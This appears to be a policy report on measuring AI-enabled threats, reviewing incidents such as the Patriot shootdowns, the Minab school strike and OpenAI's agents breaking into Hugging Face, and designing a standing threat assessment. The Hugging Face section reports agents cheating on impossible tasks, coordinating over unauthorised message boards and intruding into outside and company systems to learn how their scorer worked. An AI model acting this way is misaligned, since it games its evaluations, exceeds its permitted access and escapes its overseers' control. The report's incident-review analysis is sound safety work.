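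The FBI's main example is ARTEX, a free program that uses a language model to carry out many of the steps of a break-in. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the program was released in July and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. Criminals were using it by August, according to an FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which describes intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI issued its first alert on 13 November, about three months after criminal use began.

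The combined evidence from the three countries makes a real increase very likely, as the Five Eyes agencies had warned in June. Nobody yet knows how large the increase is or how much of it AI caused.

### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Outsiders can learn from a war some of what armies withhold about how well their weapons work. Ukraine is the most informative case because both sides recover each other's drones and film many attacks. An engineer who opens a captured drone can see whether it has the camera and computing power to follow a target after losing its radio link. If troops switch to steering drones through a fibre-optic cable, advisers can infer that jamming works and that the troops do not yet trust the software to finish an attack alone. Such choices are better evidence than press releases because they cost armies money.

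The war also shows how the technology spreads. The Russian freelancers whom Anthropic caught using Claude used footage of combat in Ukraine to train their software to recognise targets. A Russian espionage group, which the company also caught using Claude, stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Advisers can learn from these cases what developers want and what they still lack.

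The strikes in Gaza and Iran are harder to learn from because the AI that matters there mostly proposes targets. Bomb fragments don't reveal whether the Habsora software or an intelligence officer suggested the target. To find out what the software contributed, an investigator needs its recommendation, the evidence behind it and a record of who checked it. The army that carried out the strike holds all three.

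Outsiders can still estimate the most time officers could have spent checking each target. If ten officers, each working 12 hours, approve 200 targets in a day, they have an average of at most 36 minutes for each. If they approve 2,000, they have less than four. An advisory body could make the same calculation for US forces using Maven in Iran if it had reliable figures for targets and staff. The result would show how closely people could have checked the targets, but not how often the system was wrong. To find that out, somebody has to establish who was in the buildings, which people can dispute bitterly even for a single strike, as they have for the one on a school in Minab.

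Claims by combatants and weapons manufacturers are weak evidence because almost every party gains from slanting them. Manufacturers want to sell weapons as proven in battle, and an army may want its enemy to fear its drones. After a mistake, the same army may stress that a human made the decision, or blame the software. Its enemy gains from claiming that it lets machines decide whom to kill. Many of these parties also use "AI" loosely, for anything from a simple autopilot to a system that picks its own targets.

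Even genuine footage can mislead if it shows only successes. If a unit launches 1,000 drones, hits 300 targets and publishes its 50 best videos, viewers see only hits, although 70% of the drones missed. Advisers should give more weight to claims that damage the side making them, such as an army's admission that its drones fail in fog, and to points on which both sides agree. They should also check what has been left out, especially the number of attempts.

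### Who gets counted

AI companies see only their own users. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated checks or its own investigations. The sample is large, but it includes only people Anthropic caught. All six of its weapons cases come from China, Russia and Yemen, perhaps partly because the company looks for people who evade its regional restrictions. Some misuse is also hidden among legitimate customers. One criminal worked for about three weeks with an access key stolen from a victim, whose account would have looked genuine.

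Models that people download and run themselves leave no central record. The Chinese researcher with the Taiwanese targets was running such a model alongside Claude. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, the operator of a platform for researchers used models with weaker safeguards for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the operator's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Stricter safeguards can therefore push misuse to places where nobody counts it, so a fall in one company's cases could mean that misuse has decreased or only that it has moved.

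Counts also change with the effort people put into looking:

Reported cases = actual cases × share detected × share reported

If investigators detect 40% of attacks instead of 20%, the count doubles even if the number of attacks stays the same. In Japan, the daily rate rose about fivefold, so better detection and reporting could explain the whole rise only if fewer than one in five breaches had reached the regulator in September. That seems unlikely but not impossible, and a backlog or one breached supplier could also account for part of the rise.

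ARTEX shows how publicity can distort a count of a tool's criminal users. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies kept circulating. ThreatRoundup cites a search that found 8,427 installations visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of them first seen after the withdrawal. The number of criminal users could be well below that count, because some installations belong to researchers who studied the tool in response to the alarm about it, or well above it, because the search could not find installations behind firewalls.

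Companies also choose whether and what to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. It also says it knows of no earlier case of a company publishing evidence that people might be misusing its platform for biological weapons. Its competitors may have published no such evidence because they have no such users, have not looked, or prefer not to say.

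A company's report may also be of little use to others. mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic's November 2025 report on an AI-run hacking campaign contained no technical data that outsiders could investigate. The September 2026 report does better by listing, for several cyber cases, traces that defenders can search for. Microsoft had also described one of the Russian espionage group's methods in July, which is the kind of independent support that the Yemen case lacks.

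### Observations that could serve as indicators

Several of these observations would make useful indicators, provided that people measure them in the same way each time.

| Possible indicator | Observation in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an attack tool's release to its criminal use | ARTEX: about a month | The first uses may go unnoticed |
| Time from first targeting to privileged access | Under three hours in some intrusions | Alerts feature the fastest cases |
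| Share of investigated breaches that involved AI agents | "Marked rise" in Britain | Investigators must all apply the same test |
| Weapons work that reaches a physical trial | One failed rocket test in Yemen | Visible only while the group uses a company's model |
| Misusers who move to tools they run themselves | Offline toolkit in Yemen; self-hosted model in China | The company loses sight of them afterwards |
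| Drones that complete an attack after losing their operator | Wreckage and footage can reveal it | Armies publish their successes |

Shares and times are better than totals because they depend less on how hard people look. If Japan's regulator asked every company whether investigators had found signs of an AI agent, and published the percentage each month, other governments could learn more from that percentage than from the total of 830. The question would need a fixed definition and a "don't know" option, since attackers can remove the traces. Some ARTEX users leave the program's name in their network traffic, so a count based on that name would mostly identify careless users.

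Technical skill is becoming a poor indicator of how dangerous an attacker is. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state or a well-funded gang, but Anthropic reports that individuals now run campaigns that recently needed many skilled people. In its study of banned accounts, high-risk users stood out by how they organised the AI to carry out linked steps, and no longer by their technical ability. An agency that still looks for expertise would underestimate a beginner with a good set of AI agents.

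When threats are too rare for counts to be useful, advisers can watch for groups moving from one stage to the next. The group in Yemen went from writing software to firing a rocket, and that step is better evidence of the danger than the number of its requests or accounts. Governments could agree in advance that a physical test by such a group triggers closer checks on the parts it would need. This would work even if they didn't know how much the AI had helped.

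## Reviews after an incident: what they find and how late

After an attack or accident, investigators know that it was possible, and they can read logs, question the people involved and work out what each of them knew at the time. Most tests examine one capability at a time, but many accidents come from several small faults that coincide. Investigators may also find that a machine worked as designed, but that its operators had learned to trust it too much or never received a message. Forecasts and laboratory trials rarely reveal such problems, which is the best argument for post-incident review. But a review can happen only after something has gone wrong, and its findings may take years to come out or never come out.

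| Incident | Date of harm | Who investigated | First official or commissioned findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot batteries shoot down two friendly aircraft | March and April 2003 | Defense Science Board | January 2005, about 21 months later |
| Hackers read US government email hosted by Microsoft | Mid-2023 | Cyber Safety Review Board | Spring 2024, about ten months later |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | 26 August 2026, about six weeks later |
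| US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran | 28 February 2026 | An officer chosen by the Pentagon | None by 26 November 2026, almost nine months later |

### The Patriot in Iraq

The US Army used Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to defend against ballistic missiles. The batteries also shot down an American and a British fighter in separate incidents, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

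That August, a task force of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's advisory committee, began to examine how the system had performed. It had much better access than outsiders usually get. Over seven meetings it received about 40 briefings, including some from Army and Air Force investigators, Central Command, the National Security Agency and Raytheon, which makes the Patriot. Several members worked for defence contractors, which gave them expertise and a possible conflict of interest, but their conclusions were blunt.

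The Defense Science Board (2005) identified three main faults. Mode IV, the equipment that should have told Patriot crews which aircraft were friendly, performed very poorly. Crews also received little information from other radars, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

That much automation makes sense under heavy missile attack, when people may be too slow to respond. But in 30 days the batteries engaged nine missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If, for illustration, the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. Anyone who knew roughly how many flights the coalition planned could have done this calculation before the invasion. Testing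 the missile alone would not have prompted it, because the danger came from the combination of software, training and crowded airspace.

Mode IV had already performed badly in many training exercises, and the Pentagon had not fixed it. The task force wrote that it "remains puzzled" about why the problem never attracted enough support for a proper repair. The records were too incomplete to establish the exact causes of each shooting, but identifying this likely contributor beforehand did not require better forecasting.

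The review covered successes as well as accidents. The batteries had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. Giving operators more control might therefore save aircraft but let a missile through, a risk that a panel looking only at the accidents could easily have missed. The task force still recommended more operator control, along with repairs to Mode IV and protected routes for returning aircraft.

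It is harder to find out what changed. After the summary came out, SpaceNews reported that the Pentagon still had to do more to prevent such incidents. The Patriot's planned successor, with better links to other radars, would not fully replace it until about 2015. The full report is classified and the public summary has only three pages of findings, so outsiders could not see how often Mode IV had failed or use those figures to check whether the repairs worked.

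### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major hacks. It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, according to Barnabi's *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*. Members came from government agencies and private companies. According to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*, they had a direct path to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the President, who could make sure their recommendations were carried out. The NTSB can legally compel witnesses to give evidence, but the cyber board's authority came from a presidential order, and it relied on companies to cooperate.

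In mid-2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for the US government. According to Lawfare, the US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the intrusion was preventable, identified failures in the response and criticised Microsoft's security culture. It also recommended changes to how companies protect their systems and disclose incidents. Showing that a company as a whole handles security badly requires examining how its staff and managers make decisions, as well as testing its software for flaws.

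The word "preventable" suggests that Microsoft could have used better safeguards at the time, but almost any intrusion looks preventable once investigators know how the attackers got in. The word is weaker evidence of an ignored warning than the Patriot exercises, in which people had watched the same equipment fail.

The board had begun but never finished a fourth review, of the Salt Typhoon campaign, in which hackers linked to China penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies. In January 2025, immediately after President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a memo that described this as part of "eliminating the misuse of resources". Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*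 (2025) notes that the department also removed all members of its AI Safety and Security Board.

When Lawfare examined the board's status after the dismissals, the administration had appointed no new members. It had repealed other orders on cybersecurity but kept the one that created the board. Senators including Mark Warner have urged the department to re-establish the board, and under that order the administration would need only to appoint members. Meanwhile, the government has lost the group best placed to check whether Microsoft followed the board's advice.

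### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. On 29 July, while its own inquiry was still under way, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published four weeks later.

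They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, or search the company's systems themselves.

The reviewers had only about 285 transcripts for their first two visits. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third, and they revised their account considerably. For example, they had mistaken the name of one of the leading agents for a phase of the agents' project. Publishing after the first visit would have given the public an earlier but less accurate account.

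The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They report that these agents made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and might have lied without anyone noticing. Future reviews of large AI incidents will probably have the same problem, though reviewers could at least use a model that was not involved.

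METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the review. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and could remove any non-public information. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning and suggested changes of emphasis and tone, some of which the investigators made. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would help. It also left out the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period under review.

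In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, Wijk and colleagues say that the report notes anything important to their conclusions that OpenAI removed. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. The admission makes the report more trustworthy, but reviewers who depend on invitations still have a reason to be gentle with their hosts. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy wanted companies to give neutral investigators the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has, and suggested that the law should require this after sufficiently serious incidents.

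Even so, the investigators found causes that a test score would not have revealed. By mistake, around 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and agents given one of these tended to look for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up a message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

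The review has less evidence on why some agents joined in and others did not. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts came only from those that had used the message board. Without a sample of the others, nobody can tell whether they had refused, had easier tasks or had never found the board.

There had been earlier warning signs. METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that on 26 June one gained administrator access to the system where the main board later appeared. It would be useful to know whether staff noticed either before July and what they did about it, but this was not among the seven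 questions OpenAI had agreed to. The review therefore cannot establish whether OpenAI missed the warnings or ignored them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths.

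According to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. By mid-March, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and a formal investigation had begun. The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, which ran the war. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it, Egypt Independent reports.

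In early July the Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final accounting. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure from Congress later that month. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed another Bloomberg story that the report had been nearly finished for months but would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. By 26 November the Pentagon had released no findings. If these accounts are right, the investigator took about two months to produce a first version, and much of the delay since then has come from decisions about when to publish.

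Public knowledge of the causes therefore comes from leaks and satellite images. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the school from a neighbouring military base since between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed a painted sports field and blue and pink walls, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target. An analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's computer systems did not share it, according to a Los Angeles Times story summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

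Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had also ignored repeated, more recent warnings to recheck the old intelligence, although the software used to develop targets displayed alerts (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased review also blamed reliance on Maven, Palantir's AI system, and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

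Others dispute that AI was to blame. The former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* think the site was probably on a list of targets that the military had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the day or two before the strike.

These accounts may all be partly true. People could have left the wrong label in a database for years, and Maven could then have helped the error lead to a strike before anyone checked it. To judge how much the software mattered, an outsider would need to know whether the officers who approved the strike saw the alerts, and how long they had to respond. The unpublished report may contain this information. Leaks are less reliable, because the people who talk to reporters may want to blame another agency, a contractor or a machine.

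Minab is the clearest of the four cases in which people seem to have known about the problem beforehand. An analyst had noticed the school seven years before the strike. An advisory body could have written an excellent paper in 2025 on the dangers of old targeting data and still told the military only what its own software was already displaying.

Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, who briefed the Patriot task force three times, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He thinks that AI can speed up this kind of error and that the biggest risk is nobody checking the results afterwards. He also says that armed forces don't get AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

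### Warnings seen in hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to see it as more predictable than it was. An investigator who already knows that a school was bombed will find the 2019 note and wonder how anyone could have missed it. But for the officers preparing the strike, the school was one of more than 1,000 sites that US and Israeli forces hit in the first 24 hours.

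To judge whether the officers were careless, a reviewer needs to know how many other targets carried the same alert. If it appeared on 600 of 1,000 targets, the officers would probably have come to treat it as routine, and the remedy would be to update the data or strike fewer targets. If it appeared on only ten, they would have had time to check every one, and ignoring it would be much harder to excuse. Either case could produce the same headline about ignored warnings, and no published account of Minab gives the number.

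Reviewers can reduce this bias by counting the warnings that came to nothing, or by asking colleagues who don't know the outcome to assess the original evidence. The Patriot task force did something similar when it compared the accidents with the thousands of flights that passed safely. Experts can also help by recording what surprised them, as one of the Hugging Face investigators did in a personal account titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Researchers who study AI misbehaviour knew that agents sometimes cheat on tests, but this investigator, at least, had not expected them to do it in this way.

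### When a warning is not enough

The worked model of early assessment used a single figure, w, for the chance that a warning comes in time and the government acts on it. The Patriot and Minab cases suggest splitting it in two:

w = chance of a timely warning × chance that someone acts on it

The model set w at 0.3, which would follow if timely warnings came for 90% of threats and officials acted on a third of them. Perfect forecasting would raise the 90% to 100%, but w only to 0.33. Acting on two thirds of the warnings would double w to 0.6. For a threat with a 2% chance of occurring each year, and with the model's other figures unchanged, perfect forecasting would add about $33 million a year to the expected benefit, and acting on two thirds of the warnings would add about $294 million.

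If officials already act on nearly every warning but rarely get one, forecasting is the better investment. Four cases cannot show which situation is more common. They also probably make ignored warnings look more common than they are, because investigators search old files after a disaster until they find someone who was worried, but nobody does this for threats that never materialised.

Still, the Patriot case suggests that reviewers can find faults before anyone dies. Mode IV failed in training without harming anyone, and the task force later identified the same problem as one of the main faults in Iraq. If a group with the task force's access had reviewed those exercises, and someone with a budget had been required to respond to its findings, the Pentagon might have repaired the equipment before the invasion.

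## What a standing threat assessment would involve

As of July 2026, the United States had no permanent body that combined what AI companies and intelligence agencies each know about misuse. Hersman (2026), who used to run the Pentagon agency that counters unconventional weapons, argues for creating one in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. The argument is based on a dispute in June over two of Anthropic's models. Officials and the company had to settle it without agreed rules or shared facts.

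### The Mythos episode

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its model Mythos Preview, because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a general release. This gave defenders time to fix their software before attackers had an equally good tool. By June the company also had Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those it employs. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. Greenberg Traurig's legal summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, explains that officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with certain hacking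 tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government relied on its export powers, which it was not known to have used in this way before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order.

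Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted this done through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome "a fragile truce". Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, link the government's stricter oversight to fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

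Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game", in which the players make up the rules as they go. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the order was justified. Lawfare reports that Anthropic claims many openly available models had the same vulnerability. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. A testing team could have checked the claim, probably within days, by trying the same requests on several other models.

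The government's testers examined the safeguards before general access returned. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* reports Anthropic's statement that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had found both the new safeguards and the earlier ones "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the testers thought highly of the earlier safeguards, whose weakness had prompted the order. Strong safeguards can still have one serious gap, but nobody has published the evidence that would show whether these did.

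*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues that governments that first learn of a model from a company's announcement can only react, and may overreact. It recommends telling them before and during training, so that testers, police and cyber agencies can prepare. The Mythos case suggests that early notice is not enough. Officials had known about the first Mythos model since April at the latest, but had not agreed with the company on which findings would justify a withdrawal.

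Some officials wanted to go further and license models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, proposed a system like the one for approving new drugs, according to Lawfare. A licensing office would also need a threat assessment to know which abilities are dangerous and in whose hands.

### The bodies that closed

The United States used to have more formal arrangements of this kind for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In 1994 Congress created the Counterproliferation Program Review Committee, in which the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies reviewed their work against such weapons. Its fifteenth report, *Report on Activities and Programs for Countering Proliferation and NBC Terrorism* (2009), had a 46-page public summary and a classified volume containing an overview of the threat and a review of progress on the 2007 recommendations.

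The committee reported every year until Congress switched it to every second year in the defence act for fiscal 2008. The same act extended the committee only to 2013, when the reports ended. The committee was never a complete model for a threat assessment, since it mostly reviewed the government's own programmes, of which it counted more than 200. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an audit from 2000, found that officials were generally satisfied with the exchange of information, but that the committee had done little to find and remove duplicated research.

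The Threat Reduction Advisory Committee brought in outside experts, up to 21 of them under the Department of Defense's *Amendment of the Threat Reduction Advisory Committee* (2013). Inside Defense (2019) reports that they held a classified meeting in August 2019 on whether the chemical and biological weapons treaties were still viable for the United States. The Department of Defense's *Termination of the Threat Reduction Advisory Committee* (2019) closed the committee on 16 December 2019. From 2008 to 2017, the military's Strategic Command also held yearly conferences where technical staff and policy officials worked on the same problems. Arnold and Mauroni write that the conferences lost momentum after another command took over the subject in 2018, and stopped after 2023.

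Both committees gave officials regular meetings and a written record to consult, which the government and Anthropic lacked in June 2026. But neither committee was set up to study AI, and nobody can show that either would have handled the Mythos dispute better.

### Four plans for a replacement

Hersman's plan, an "AI threat fusion center", is the most ambitious. Companies and agencies would exchange classified and commercially sensitive information there every day. Its staff would test models against secret intelligence, pass on warnings in a crisis, and judge whether publishing a particular dataset would help someone build a weapon. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and test findings, but not logs that identify users. Regulators and police could not use this material to punish the companies. Hersman would start with biological threats, because agencies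 and companies already have ways to warn one another about cyber threats.

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a smaller system. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, would join CAISI as the central point for information on AI risks. The memo also proposes agreeing on indicators in advance and attaching a response to each, such as tighter export controls. An emergency council of outside experts with security clearance would meet if an incident passed a set level of severity. The memo also recommends that CAISI test models that companies use only internally, which may be more capable than any on the market.

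*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, proposes the clearest fixed reporting cycle. A working group of agencies would report to Congress every quarter on the progress of AI, what it meant for national security, what the agencies had done, and how much risk remained. Congress could name events that would require a more detailed report. The report also proposes a review board for AI incidents with full-time members and the power to compel evidence, which the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked.

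*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contains the least demanding proposal. Agencies would share threat intelligence and weapons expertise with companies, as the US nuclear security agency already does when it tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. Companies would publish how they manage risks, and an existing office would handle findings too sensitive to publish.

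| Plan | Where the information would meet | Fixed cycle of assessments | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hersman | A new center, which companies help govern | No | Share voluntarily, with legal protection |
| Rosen and Covino | The intelligence director's office, with CAISI | No, but indicators with agreed responses | Negotiate access for testers |
| Egan and colleagues | CAISI and a working group of agencies | Quarterly | Share voluntarily, with compulsion as a fallback |
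| CSET | Existing agencies | No | Publish risk management; by law if necessary |

The plans differ most in how they treat companies. Companies will probably share more with a center that cannot punish them, but a company with something to hide can stay silent. Egan and colleagues therefore want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory disclosure now, in case voluntary sharing fails. A law can combine the two approaches by requiring companies to report a short list of serious findings and protecting whatever else they choose to share.

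A legal duty to report at fixed intervals would not be unusual. Egan and colleagues note that Congress requires some reports every month and others every five years, and the US Code (published by GovInfo) has required yearly reports on compliance with arms control agreements for decades. By contrast, the commission on AI and national security that Congress ordered in the defence act for fiscal 2019 wrote almost 800 pages and did not continue. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, one week before the Mythos order, gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships for sharing threat intelligence and testing models jointly. Hersman sees it as a series of ad hoc arrangements focused on cyber threats. Such a deadline can start an exchange of information, but it doesn't require anyone to assess the same threats again a year later.

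### From mandate to evidence

None of the four plans includes checking whether earlier judgements were right. A complete cycle would need that check and several other steps, some of which existing bodies have already tried.

A standing threat assessment would first need a mandate. A law or treaty should let its experts cover both AI-enabled weapons and security misuse, and compare them with older weapons. Members need fixed terms and the right to publish without a minister's approval. They should not also issue licences or export orders. CAISI, for example, belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Anthropic. If CAISI ran the assessment, its staff would judge the evidence behind their own department's decisions.

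Next, the experts collect evidence from published research, tests, developers and intelligence agencies. Testing is well established. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, and that developers sometimes provide models with weakened safeguards so that testers can see what the safeguards would normally block. Some developers also exchange warnings about attacks and dangerous abilities through an industry association, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. Intelligence agencies have to supply most of the evidence on intent.

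Evidence on military AI has to be gathered another way, because so few outsiders can test it. UN bodies have issued open calls for written evidence. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) favour this approach in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, partly because diplomats can use the published replies to find engineers and laboratories to consult later. But many technical experts never hear about the calls, and organisations in poorer countries often lack the staff to answer them. Contributors also cannot see how far their evidence shaped the final report. A standing body could fix this last problem with little effort by listing, under each judgement, the submissions that changed it.

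The experts then enter each threat in a register. Each entry should specify a countable event, a deadline, a few indicators with thresholds, and who will measure them. "AI makes cyberattacks worse" would not qualify. For autonomous drones, the event might be that investigators have recovered, by a given date, drone wreckage from at least three armed forces showing that the drones could choose their own targets.

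### Grading a threat

The experts need a common scale to rank the entries. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapt one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The hazard is the source of harm, such as a weapon that misidentifies targets. Exposure is the people and things within its reach, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. Response is whatever reduces the danger, such as a remote off switch or a rule against using the weapon in towns. These factors can reinforce one another, as when a malfunction in a long-range weapon goes unnoticed because its operators are far away.

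From this analysis the assessors estimate how severe the harm would be and how likely, and then read a grade from a matrix:

| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
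| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Assessors also rate the knowledge behind each estimate as strong, medium or weak, depending on the data, the assumptions and how far experts agree. Weak knowledge can raise a danger's grade. For example, if assessors put the chance of mistaken targeting below 20% but their knowledge is weak, they might grade it like a danger with a well-supported chance of 20–40%.

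This method is good for comparing autonomous weapons, but it would need changes for rare disasters. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. Both that and a 19% chance, which is more than 60 times as high, would count as low in the matrix. Bands that widen tenfold, such as 0.1–1% and 1–10%, would separate the two. The grade for a serious harm also jumps from negligible to high at 20%. Blanchard and colleagues present the matrix as a starting point and mention continuous scales as one alternative. A simple precaution is to publish the probability and the strength of the knowledge next to every grade.

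The framework also separates the size of a risk from how much risk people are willing to accept. Blanchard and colleagues think a forum with many kinds of participants should decide what is acceptable, since that involves weighing military advantage against the protection of civilians. In a standing assessment, the experts would therefore grade the risks and leave governments to decide what to tolerate.

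### Warnings, replies and corrections

A yearly report would be too slow for cyber threats, so the experts should be able to issue a warning whenever an indicator passes its threshold. Somebody should repeat the measurement before they issue the warning. In each warning, they should name the response the government agreed to in advance.

The counterproliferation committee's two volumes are a precedent for publishing one version of an assessment and restricting another. Secret details can stay in the restricted version, but both should carry the same grade, since the public will stop trusting the open version if a leak shows that the secret one was more or less alarming. Hersman adds two useful practices from intelligence work: analysts can write a version of each finding at a lower classification that companies may read, and set a date for lowering the classification of the original.

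Ministers and companies that receive a recommendation should have to answer it by a deadline, either naming an official who will carry it out or giving reasons for refusing. The head of the OPCW already responds in writing to the reviews its scientific board produces every five years. The experts would also score their own past estimates once a year, as forecasting tournaments do. After an incident, the reviewers would have to say which entries in the register their findings should change.

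| Step | Closest precedent | What the new body would add |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate and independence | The chemical treaty's board | Military AI and civilian misuse under one mandate |
| Evidence | CAISI's tests, developers' exchanges, intelligence reports | One group that sees all of it |
| Register and indicators | Rosen and Covino (proposed) | Countable events with deadlines |
| Grades | Blanchard and colleagues (proposed) | Finer bands for rare disasters |
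| Warnings between reports | Egan and colleagues (proposed) | A repeat measurement first |
| Two versions | The counterproliferation committee | The same grade in both |
| Duty to reply | The OPCW head's written responses | A deadline and a named official |
| Scoring | Forecasting tournaments | An official body that publishes its own errors |
| Incident findings | The Cyber Safety Review Board | A required link to the register |

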